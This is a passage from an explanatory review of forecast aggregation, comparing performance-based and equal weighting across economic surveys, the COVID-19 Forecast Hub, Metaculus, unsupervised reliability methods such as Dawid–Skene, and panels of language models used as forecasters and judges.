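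Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone report in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* that optimal weights are workable on this survey, even with many forecasters, provided that no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. These limits act as a form of shrinkage, preventing the large positive and negative weights that an unrestricted formula can produce when forecasters give nearly identical forecasts.

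Su and colleagues' method, which mixes past accuracy with current forecasts, tended to rely more on past accuracy as the number of forecasters grew. It did consistently well when neither source of information dominated.

### COVID-19 forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from academic, government and industry teams and combined them into forecasts that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in official communications. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) tested whether past performance should affect how the Hub combined the teams' forecasts. A "trained" ensemble uses past performance to choose or weight its members, while an "untrained" one gives every member equal weight.

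Each team forecast the number of reported cases or deaths one to four weeks ahead, giving 7 quantiles for cases and 23 for deaths. The Hub scored these with the weighted interval score, which penalises each quantile for its distance from the outcome. If a team's 97.5% quantile for weekly deaths is 200 and 300 people die, the penalty is 2 × 0.975 × 100 = 195, because the team had given only a 2.5% chance of more than 200 deaths. If 100 people die, the penalty is 2 × 0.025 × 100 = 5. The score is the average penalty over all the quantiles, and lower is better.

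Because many teams skipped some weeks or states, the researchers compared each pair of models only on forecasts both had made, then combined these comparisons into a relative score. A simple baseline that projected the latest number forward scored 1, and better models scored lower.

The trained ensemble used the ten models with the best relative scores over the previous 12 weeks. It gave each model a weight proportional to

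exp(−θ × relative score)

Every week, a computer chose the value of θ that would have given the best combined forecasts over those 12 weeks. The table shows how θ affects the weights of three invented models.

| Relative score | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 5 | θ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33% | 40% | 67% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 33% | 24% | 2% |
| 1.1 | 33% | 27% | 9% | 0% |

The researchers then took the weighted mean or weighted median of the models' forecasts at each quantile. They trained the weights only on the figures available at the time, because health departments sometimes revised their numbers substantially. Training on the corrected data would have given the weights an unfair advantage.

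Trained ensembles did better than untrained ones during development, which ran from July 2020 to April 2021. The researchers then stopped changing their methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The trained ensembles still did better on deaths, where the weighted median beat the equal-weight median nearly every week. But the trained ensembles did worse on cases. The weighted median's average score there, measured in weekly cases per state, was about 2,400 worse than the equal-weight median's.

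Ray and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from how the individual models behaved. Rising cases give an early warning of rising deaths, but nothing gives an equally clear warning of rising cases. A few models were consistently good at predicting deaths, and the trained ensemble gave them more weight. The best recent models for cases often just extended the current trend, which works well until the trend changes.

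### Weights that arrive too late

The case ensemble had done well for months while it included a model called LNQ-ens1. Forecasts from that model stopped in June 2021, and much of the weight moved to another model, Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It then predicted continued growth as the wave began to fade, and within a few weeks it had the worst score.

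The trained ensemble raised the model's weight just as that model's forecasts were getting worse. Much the same happened during the Omicron wave in January 2022, when JHUAPL-Bucky was one of the few models to predict the rise but then overshot near the peak. Some delay in adjusting weights is unavoidable, because nobody can score a four-week forecast until four weeks have passed.

The researchers also calculated the best weights for each week once the outcomes were known. One week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's, so even an aggregator that learned them perfectly after each week would have struggled to choose good weights for the next.

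In January 2022 the researchers tried limiting how much weight any one model could receive. For cases, a limit of 20% or 30% greatly improved the average score, mostly through better forecasts near the peaks. For deaths, a limit of 30% or more made little difference, because the ensemble seldom gave one model a large weight anyway. A limit of 10%, which gives all ten models the same weight, didn't help with either. The Hub adopted a 30% limit that month. The researchers chose it after seeing the failures it was meant to prevent, so these results probably overstate how much it would help in a new wave.

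The trained ensembles did not transfer well to Europe, where they did worse than the equal-weight median for both cases and deaths in a test on 32 countries over the same period. Roughly half the European models covered only a few countries, so a group of ten top models could leave some countries with very few forecasts. Ray and colleagues suggest including every model or setting weights separately for groups of countries, but they tested neither idea on the European data.

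Using a median instead of a mean improved forecasts more reliably than weighting by past performance did. Teams sometimes submitted wildly wrong forecasts because of software errors or faulty data. In February 2021, for example, a backlog of deaths in Ohio appeared in the data as a sudden spike, and some models projected it forward. The equal-weight mean occasionally failed badly in such weeks, while the median was much more stable. The Hub switched to an equal-weight median in July 2020. It kept the median for case forecasts, but in November 2021 it moved to the trained ensemble for death forecasts.

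In a more recent study, people made weekly forecasts of peak influenza hospitalisations in ten US states during the 2023–24 season. The performance-weighted and equal-weight forecasts were both too low at the start of the season, and only the performance-weighted one became more certain around the peak. This is weak evidence for weighting, because greater certainty is useful only if the narrower ranges still contain the true number.

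### Metaculus's two forecasts

For several years, the forecasting platform Metaculus combined its users' forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts and ignores users' track records. The Metaculus Prediction used a model to calibrate and weight each user, and also moved the result closer to 0% or 100%.

The weights relied on a reputation score, which started at −0.5 for new users. After each question, the system updated each user's score according to how many points they had earned compared with other users. These points depended on both accuracy and participation, so a user who joined a question late could lose reputation even with a good forecast.

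On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, about 1% better than the Community Prediction's 0.108. Metaculus retired the weighted forecast in November 2024, although users can still see it in a tool for comparing aggregation methods. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, the platform's main forecast is still a time-weighted combination of everyone's forecasts.

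The timing of scoring can change a Brier score by far more than 0.001. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* discusses why the Community Prediction's Brier score could be either 0.092 or about 0.126. The lower figure uses the forecasts standing when the questions resolved, and the higher one covers the whole time they were open. Weights could help more at one stage than another, which a single score would not show.

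*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, by a Metaculus employee, found a clearer advantage for the weighted forecast, the Metaculus Prediction. Across 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each, it scored better on average than the Community Prediction in most comparisons, though its advantage may have been smaller on questions with larger crowds. The author suggests that extremizing, weighting and a better way of averaging may all have contributed. The comparison can't separate their effects, so track records may explain little of even this gain.

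The analysis also tested whether a few people with good records could replace the crowd. For each question, it selected the 5 to 30 users with the highest reputation at the time and calculated the recency-weighted median of their forecasts.

- The top five did worse than everyone outside the top five.
- The top 30 did better than everyone else on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but worse on questions with more.
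- None of the selected groups clearly beat the full crowd.
- Removing the users with the lowest reputation made the crowd's forecast slightly worse.

These results seem to conflict with the success of superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project, who worked together and knew that the project had selected them. The Metaculus groups, by contrast, existed only in the analysis. Their members had no special duty to follow a question, and their forecasts could become out of date while a larger crowd kept updating. Users with low reputations may also have been newcomers rather than poor forecasters, which would explain why removing them didn't help.

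### Why weighting looks worse here than on expert panels

Short track records are the best-tested explanation for the forecast combination puzzle, which Smith and Wallis examined through simulations and a re-analysis. But they can't fully explain why weighting did better on expert panels. Those panels often had only about ten seed questions, while the European Central Bank's survey had collected about 50 quarterly rounds by 2011. If record length were the main difference, weights should have done worse on the panels. They may have done better partly because the classical model scores each expert separately and doesn't estimate the correlations between them, much as Smith and Wallis recommend.

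Another explanation is that members of an economic survey are too similar for weights to matter. They do the same job, use much of the same data and can read each other's forecasts. Poor forecasters may also leave, or analysts may remove them. Elliott and Liao's results support this explanation for US growth forecasts, but they studied only people who shared more than 40 forecast periods, and these long-serving members may be more alike than the rest. The explanation fits Metaculus less well, because anyone can join.

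Changing conditions affect archives more than panels, because experts on a panel usually answer the seed and target questions in the same session and their skill has no time to change. The Hub's results are the best evidence for this explanation. The same method succeeded on deaths, where some models stayed good, and failed on cases, where the best model kept changing. Deaths were also easier to forecast, so the comparison was not a controlled test. Ray and colleagues suggest letting the weights depend on whether cases are rising or falling. That would test the explanation more directly, but it would require records that cover several waves.

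The scoring method may also matter. Economic studies often score only a point forecast, such as 2% growth, so experts get no credit for an accurate range. Comparing point forecasts would therefore miss the main advantage of the weighted pools on professional panels, which was their narrower ranges.

The Hub scored whole distributions, so a point-forecast benchmark can't explain its poor results on cases. But it combined forecasts one quantile at a time, which produced ranges about as wide as a typical model's. The panel studies merged the experts' distributions, which makes the equal-weight pool much wider when experts disagree and gives performance weights more room to improve on it. Merging the distributions in the Hub's archive, with equal weights and then with performance weights, would show how much of the difference between the two literatures comes from the method of combination.

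## Estimating reliability when the answers are unknown

Tournament organisers and central banks can score their forecasters because they eventually learn what happened. An AI system that labels thousands of online comments, or reconciles several doctors' readings of an old scan, may never receive the right answers and often has no seed questions. In such cases, several methods can estimate each adviser's reliability from the pattern of which advisers agree with each other.

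### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the classic method for patient records, where the entries contain errors and the true response may be unavailable. If the true answers were known, it would be easy to calculate each adviser's error rates. If the error rates were known, Bayes' rule would give the probable answers. The algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

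1. Guess the probability of each answer, for example from the share of advisers who gave it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and estimate each adviser's error rates and how common each answer is.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three advisers answer four yes-or-no questions. The last two columns show the probability that the true answer is yes.

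| Item | A | B | C | First guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | 67% | 84% |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 91% |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | no | yes | no | 33% | 34% |

The first guesses add up to 2.33 true yeses and 1.67 true noes, so yes has a starting probability of 2.33 / 4 = 58%. Adviser A said yes to items 1 and 2, which account for 1.67 of the 2.33 yeses and 0.33 of the 1.67 noes. A therefore says yes 71% of the time when the truth is yes and 20% of the time when it is no. The same calculation gives 86% and 60% for B, and 57% and 40% for C.

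On item 1, A and B said yes and C said no. The two possibilities compare as follows:

- True answer yes: 0.583 × 0.714 × 0.857 × 0.429 = 0.153
- True answer no: 0.417 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.030

The new probability of yes is 0.153 / (0.153 + 0.030) = 84%. The advisers now have unequal influence. Switching A's answer from no to yes multiplies the odds of yes by 10, while switching B's multiplies them by 4 and C's by 2.

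As the rounds continue, the probability for item 4 climbs to 61% by the fourth and then approaches 100%, although two of the three advisers said no. The algorithm ends up rating B as always right. It estimates seven numbers from only 12 votes, so it can fit chance patterns in the data. It also works only if the advisers are generally better than chance, because the votes would fit equally well if every true answer were reversed and the advisers were usually wrong.

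The method works well with more data and independent errors. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators labelling 1,500 items, with three to seven votes per item. Dawid–Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting. The simulated annotators made their mistakes independently, an assumption that real advisers are more likely to break than any other.

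### Choosing people who agree with others

The simpler measure in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) is how often, on average, a person makes the same decision as the others in the pool.

Suppose a colleague is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no cases, and everyone's errors are independent. An adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with that colleague in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases, while one who is right 60% of the time will agree in only 54%. If the colleague is right 40% of the time, the better adviser agrees less often than the weaker one (42% against 48%). Agreement therefore works as a measure of reliability only if people in the pool are right more than half the time on average.

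Kurvers and colleagues tested it on four datasets where the right answers were known.

| Decisions | People | Cases | Correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Melanoma in images of skin | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

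Good performers resembled each other, while poor performers made different mistakes. When Kurvers and colleagues selected people using some cases and tested them on others, 20 to 30 decisions were enough to find people clearly better than average. Groups of three similar people, deciding by majority, also did better than the average group of three. But the researchers used similarity to select people, not to weight them, and they note that a selected group can do better or worse than a majority vote of the whole pool.

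Agreeing with others was a sign of accuracy only on cases that most people got right.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but when people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, most say yes because it is large and famous, and the few who know the answer are outvoted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose also asking everyone what share of people will say yes. People who wrongly say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know about Harrisburg tend to expect to be outnumbered. The rule chooses whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted.

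Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two questions. The second is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The model's voters are ideal reasoners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
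| Share of yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| **Average prediction** | **81%** | **42%** |
| **Surprisingly popular answer** | **No** | **Yes** |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different right answers, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. The predictions supply the missing information.

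Across 490 real questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The overall figure depends on the mix of questions, and the 150 about capitals seem especially likely to produce confident but wrong majorities.

The rule also helped when people shared the same background knowledge. Each art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 artwork was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that most works are cheap, so the vote counted that fact repeatedly. The rule effectively lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

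This method needs no track record and works on a single question, even one that nobody can ever check. But it needs some people who know the answer and realise that others don't. Someone could also manipulate it by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win.

### Second-order information from language models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, looked for better ways to combine language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. If errors are independent and a model with accuracy x chooses among K options, its best weight is

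w = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

With two options, this is the log-odds weight that Shapley and Grofman use. The accuracies are unknown, so Ai and colleagues estimate them from second-order information, meaning how the models' answers relate to one another.

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of two-option questions, models 1 and 3 on 58%, and models 2 and 3 on 56%. Define a model's edge as twice its accuracy minus one, so that guessing has an edge of zero. If errors are independent, multiplying two models' edges gives twice their agreement rate minus one. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, and model 1's edge is

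√(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8

Model 1's accuracy is therefore 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for model 2 and 60% for model 3, without using any known answers. For larger panels, a method called OW-L searches for the accuracies that best fit all the agreement rates.

A second method, inverse surprising popularity (ISP), does not use the models' accuracies. With two options, it is equivalent to weighting each model's vote by how often that model agrees with the others. A third method, OW-I, estimates the accuracies by treating ISP's answers as correct.

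Ai and colleagues tested these methods on three datasets. The task in UltraFeedback is to pick the better of two chatbot responses, and in MMLU it is to answer exam questions with four options. In ARMMAN, the task is to predict whether a mother in an Indian health programme will listen to her next phone message. The table shows the accuracy of a panel of four models: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4.

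| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.1% | 90.1% | 85.5% |
| ISP | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| OW-L | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

OW-L gained 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points over majority voting, but only 0.3 to 0.6 over the much older Dawid–Skene algorithm. Using four models also favors the new methods on the two-option datasets. As long as every model agrees with the others at least half the time, ISP cannot overturn a three-to-one vote, so its gain there should come almost entirely from breaking two-to-two ties, which majority voting can't resolve. A panel of five would be a harder test because it can't tie on two options.

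Panels that included weak models had larger gains but also more risk. On ARMMAN, a panel of Phi-4 and three weaker models scored 70.1% by majority vote, 84.3% with OW-L and 68.5% with OW-I. OW-L scored exactly 84.3% in all four panels that combined Phi-4 with GPT-3.5, so it was apparently just using Phi-4's answers. That worked well, but the two methods gave very different results from the same votes, and nobody could have known which to trust without the correct answers.

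In tests by Ai and colleagues, the surprisingly popular rule beat majority voting in 15 of 16 panels on UltraFeedback but lost in all 16 on MMLU. These were only partial tests of the original idea, because they calculated each model's predictions of the others' answers from how often the models' answers had coincided across the dataset. Such averages can't capture a model's expectation that the others will get a particular question wrong. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* found the rule about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting on 871 code-review items judged by four models, though the rule improved calibration.

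### When advisers share an error

Methods based on agreement can fail badly when advisers make the same mistakes. Suppose A, B and C always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time. D and E are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent of everyone else's. With plenty of two-option questions, the methods would give these results:

| Advisers | True accuracy | Average agreement with the other four | Accuracy estimated by Dawid–Skene |
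|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 70% | 83% | 100% |
| D and E | 90% | 70% | 66% |

Both methods rank the worse advisers first. Majority voting, similarity weighting and Dawid–Skene all follow A, B and C every time, so they are right 70% of the time. The best rule would follow D and E when they agree and the trio when they disagree, and it would be right 94% of the time.

Merging the trio into a single adviser lets the calculation from agreement rates give the correct accuracies of 70%, 90% and 90%. But the same votes could also occur if A, B and C were always right, while D and E were right only 66% of the time and often made the same mistakes. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases, so the aggregator has to make an assumption about which advisers share errors. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that no rule can guarantee anything useful if errors may be correlated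 in any way. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which applied Dawid–Skene to four AI readers of administrative texts, similarly notes that without reference answers the method can at best recover the readers' consensus.

Tests on language models show that the value of agreement depends heavily on whether the models make the same errors. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy across five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation of a single answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models was a very good way to choose among 12 candidate solutions to a problem, and attributed this to the models making different errors. In the study by Ai and colleagues, at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option on 13,886 MMLU questions. Majority voting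 got 17% of these right, and the better weights in OW-L raised that to 25%.

### Methods that can resist shared errors

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models the dependence between judges directly, with a term for each pair that measures how strongly their votes go together. In the paper's example with three judges, the first and third usually agree. On one item, the first votes no and the other two vote yes. Treating the judges as independent gives a 97% probability of yes, even with the correct error rate for each judge. The true probability is 4%, because this unusual split is about 25 times as likely when the answer is no as when it is yes.

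They also tested the model on six language models acting as judges. The table shows the version that lets the links between judges vary with the true answer.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Model of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is accurate | 60% | 61% | 68% |

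These gains are much larger than those from changing the weights alone. But the method used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task, and it assumes that links between pairs of judges capture the important dependence. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking the results on a small labelled set.

The surprisingly popular rule can resist a shared error if the advisers who avoid the error expect others to make it. Suppose three of five advisers wrongly say yes and predict 90% yes votes, while the other two say no and predict 70%. The actual yes share is 60%, below the average prediction of 82%, so the rule correctly chooses no. If the two who are right instead expect 90% of people to agree with them, they predict only 10% yes votes. The average prediction then falls to 58%, below the actual share, and the rule wrongly chooses yes.

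A few known answers can help more than any of these assumptions. In the example with five advisers, the trio opposes both D and E on 25% of questions. D and E are right on 97% of those questions if they are the better advisers, and on none of them if the trio is infallible. The true answer to one such question would therefore almost settle whom to trust. An aggregator that can check only a few answers should choose questions where groups of advisers disagree. Known answers can also give Dawid–Skene a better starting point. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two language models as raters, and used 400 human-labelled items to set their initial error rates.

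## Experiments with panels of language models

A human expert can answer perhaps 20 seed questions in a day, while a language model can answer thousands at little cost. An aggregator can therefore build a long track record for every model on a panel before asking the target question. An early paper, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), pooled forecasts from twelve models without weighting them by past performance. Several newer experiments compare performance-based weights with equal weights.

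### Weights from exam questions

In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) tested panels on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question. Each model gave a probability for every option. They used a random 20% of the questions in each subject as seeds, scored the panels on the other 80%, and repeated this with five different splits.

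They call their method "Cooke weighting", but it uses neither the p-value nor the information score of the classical model. It scores a model by S, the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer on the seeds in one subject. The weights are a softmax of these scores:

weight = exp(τ × S) / (the sum of exp(τ × S) over all the models)

A larger τ concentrates weight on the best models, and τ = 0 gives equal weights. Zheng and Zhang set τ to 1, which makes each model's weight proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers. For example, a model that gave the right answers to two seed questions probabilities of 80% and 20% has a geometric mean of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%.

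These weights can be close to equal. The table shows the weights the formula gives a panel of seven models, based on each model's average MMLU-Pro score. In the experiment itself, the weights varied by subject.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Geometric mean probability of the right answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 55% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.5% | 47% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8% | 32% | 14% |
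| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 72.3% | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 69.2% | 17% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67.2% | 25% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.9% | 20% | 9% |

Equal weights would give each model 14%. Claude gets about three times the weight of the lowest model, whereas the classical model can give one expert several hundred times the weight of another after ten seeds. The weights differ less here because the formula averages the log scores. If it used their total over 20 seeds, Claude would get about 26 times Gemini's weight instead of 1.2 times. With averages, a longer record makes the weights more reliable but not more extreme.

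The log score also penalises confident mistakes. Qwen 3.5 35B was right more often than GPT-OSS 20B but got less weight because it more often gave a high probability to a wrong answer.

The next table shows how often each method chose the right answer, first for a panel of three strong models and then for the mixed panel of seven.

| Method | Three models, MMLU | Three models, MMLU-Pro | Seven models, MMLU | Seven models, MMLU-Pro |
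|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 93.8% | 87.8% | 93.6% | 88.0% |
| Majority vote | 94.2% | 87.0% | 92.3% | 84.2% |
| Equal averaging | 93.9% | 86.0% | 92.1% | 83.8% |
| Weights by subject | 94.0% | 88.0% | 94.3% | 87.8% |

With three strong models, the choice of method for combining their answers made almost no difference on MMLU. On MMLU-Pro, weighting the models by track record was two percentage points more accurate than averaging them equally, but the models also differed more in accuracy there. GPT-5.4 alone was right 73.6% of the time, compared with 87.8% for Claude.

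On the mixed panel, the weights raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 83.8% to 87.8%. A single overall weight for each model reached 87.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on subject records. Mild weights can have this much effect because they can change the result of a close vote. The three models from the strong panel together hold 58% of the weight in the table, compared with 43% under equal weights, so they can outvote the other four when they agree.

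But Claude alone scored 88.0%, and anyone with the same seeds could have identified it as the best model. Any argument for using the panel on MMLU-Pro therefore has to be based on its probabilities. Claude gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 3.3% of questions, and the weighted panel did so on 1.8%. Equal averaging also reduced the rate to 1.8%, so the improvement came from averaging, not from the weights.

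### Panels with planted bad advisers

Zheng and Zhang then added artificial advisers that answered at random, confidently chose wrong answers or always picked the same option. As the number of bad advisers grew, majority voting got much worse and equal averaging declined steadily. Performance declined less when weights were based on seed questions. Under the formula, an adviser that assigned a 1% probability to every right answer would get less than a fiftieth of Claude's weight.

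A single weight per model worked nearly as well as weights by subject in those panels, because the bad advisers were bad in every subject. Zheng and Zhang therefore built harder panels from three real models and five artificial ones whose skill depended on the subject. Some of the artificial models were specialists, accurate in one subject and unreliable elsewhere, while others were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics.

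| Artificial advisers | Questions | Equal averaging | One weight per model | Weights by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Biology | 98.1% | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Specialists | Business | 97.9% | 88.4% | 100% |
| Specialists | Economics | 93.5% | 90.2% | 96.4% |
| Specialists | All subjects | 92.6% | 89.4% | 94.2% |
| Wrong about economics | Economics | 67.4% | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Wrong about economics | All subjects | 92.2% | 94.6% | 97.4% |

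When the panel included specialists, giving each model one overall weight did worse than weighting all models equally, because a specialist's poor record in other subjects reduced its influence on the one subject it knew. Zheng and Zhang programmed these advisers to be right or wrong, so the differences may be much smaller on real panels. The same problem could still arise wherever an aggregator combines different kinds of question into one record.

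Weighting models separately by subject works better than giving each model a single weight only when each subject has enough seed questions. With five seed questions per subject, the mixed panel reached 85.9% accuracy using weights by subject and 86.5% using one weight per model. With fifty, the figures were 87.4% and 86.8%. An aggregator with short records could blend the two kinds of weight, much as Tiwari and colleagues blended each source's own weights with a common set.

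All these tests are favourable to track records, because the seeds and the test questions were random samples from the same exam.

### Pairs of weaker forecasting models

Forecasting questions are harder to prepare for, since nobody knows the answers when the models respond. Peng and colleagues took theirs from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts of future events and scores them once the outcomes are known. They compared 70 forecasters, each a language model with a particular prompt and set of information. From these they formed 16 overlapping groups whose members had all forecast at least 1,000 of the same yes-or-no questions.

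In each group they identified the strongest forecaster and combined the others in pairs, which gave 1,121 pairs in total. The table shows how often a pair's Brier score matched or beat the strongest forecaster's, how often it came within 5% of that score, and how often it was at least as good as both members' scores.

| Pooling rule | Matched or beat the strongest | Within 5% of the strongest | At least as good as both members |
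|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 28% | 65% | 96% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6% | 31% | 66% |
| Log-odds pool, fitted weights | 7% | 42% | 91% |
| Log-odds pool, equal weights | 5% | 33% | 61% |

Fitting the weights helped the linear pool far more than the log-odds pool. Better relative weights should have helped both, since both rules can favour one model over the other. But Peng and colleagues let the two coefficients add up to any amount. A sum below one lowers every forecast in a linear pool but only moves forecasts towards 50% in a log-odds pool.

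In one group, the fitted linear pool gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a coefficient of 0.45 and Mistral Large 0.23. If both models forecast 90%, the pooled forecast is 61%. This pair had a Brier score of 0.152, against 0.180 for the strongest model in its group. In each of the five groups with the most noticeable gains, the best pair's coefficients added up to between 0.66 and 0.79, which suggests that much of the improvement came from lowering forecasts that were generally too high.

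In one extreme case, a group of finance questions, the best linear two-model combination had coefficients of 0.54 and zero. It scored 0.201, improving on the strongest model's 0.247, and the whole gain came from cutting one model's forecasts roughly in half.

To check whether recalibration alone could explain their results, Peng and colleagues adjusted each weaker model's forecasts separately. The best adjusted model matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 7 of the 16 groups, compared with 11 for the best linear pair. Pairing therefore seems to add something beyond recalibration. But a group with 17 weaker models has 136 possible pairs, so there were many more chances for a pair to do well by luck. Peng and colleagues also left the strongest forecaster's probabilities unadjusted. Recalibrating those too would show more clearly what the second model contributes.

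They judged the pairs in retrospect, using the test questions to decide which forecaster was strongest. The top score on any set of questions is partly luck, so the 28% may slightly understate how often a pair can match the model that is really best.

Besides mixing earlier and later outcomes, the random split in the main test could separate linked parts of some ForecastBench questions, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain in only the first. One part could then help set the weights while another was used to test them. This probably had little effect on the results because there were only two coefficients to fit.

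The gains also depended on the subject. In separate tests that kept linked parts together, fitted linear pools matched or beat the strongest model for 82% of pairs on finance but only 22% on politics. The strongest models in the finance groups were easy to beat because their Brier scores were 0.21 to 0.25, hardly better than answering 50% every time, whereas the strongest models in politics scored 0.08 to 0.11.

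Larger pools did little better. The number of groups with a successful linear pool rose from 11 to 12 with three models and fell back to 11 with four or five.

### Repeated runs of one system

An aggregator can also ask the same model several times. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs ten forecasting agents on each question. Each agent searches the news independently, so the answers differ, but no agent has a better track record than another. The table gives Brier scores on a set of ForecastBench questions.

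| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest run | 0.1142 |
| Supervisor chooses one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads the forecasts and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor searches for evidence to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten runs, pushed away from 50% | 0.1076 |

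Alur and colleagues found that averaging improved the score by about 4%, with no practical difference between the mean and the median. In a larger test on 1,610 questions from prediction markets, most of the benefit came from the first five runs.

The supervisor is another language model that sees the agents' forecasts and reasoning. When it simply wrote its own forecast, it did worse than the plain mean. Alur and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it tended to give outliers too much influence. Any aggregator that sets weights by judging how convincing each argument sounds could make the same mistake.

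The version that searched for evidence listed the points the agents disagreed on, looked up facts that might settle them, and then proposed a new forecast. The system used that forecast only if the supervisor expressed high confidence in the change, and otherwise kept the mean.

This improved the mean's score by a further 1.3%, which is a small gain. The paper's two scores for single runs chosen at random, 0.1182 and 0.1199, differ by slightly more than that, although averages of ten runs are more stable. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from new evidence and how much from keeping the mean in doubtful cases, because the supervisor without search didn't have that fallback.

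A simple correction, multiplying the log-odds of the mean by √3, helped more. It turns 70% into 81%, and it improved the score by 5.6%. Alur and colleagues took the factor of √3 from earlier work by Neyman and Roughgarden instead of fitting it to these questions. A correction they fitted to a different set of questions also improved the score, lowering it to 0.1104.

### How often models make the same mistakes

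Averaging ten runs of the same model helps only a little because the runs tend to share errors. Different models can share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77.

That figure makes the models look more alike than they are, because each error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half of all events happened and two forecasters gave unrelated random probabilities with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

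Multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence, because two models that are both wrong can choose different wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which was lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

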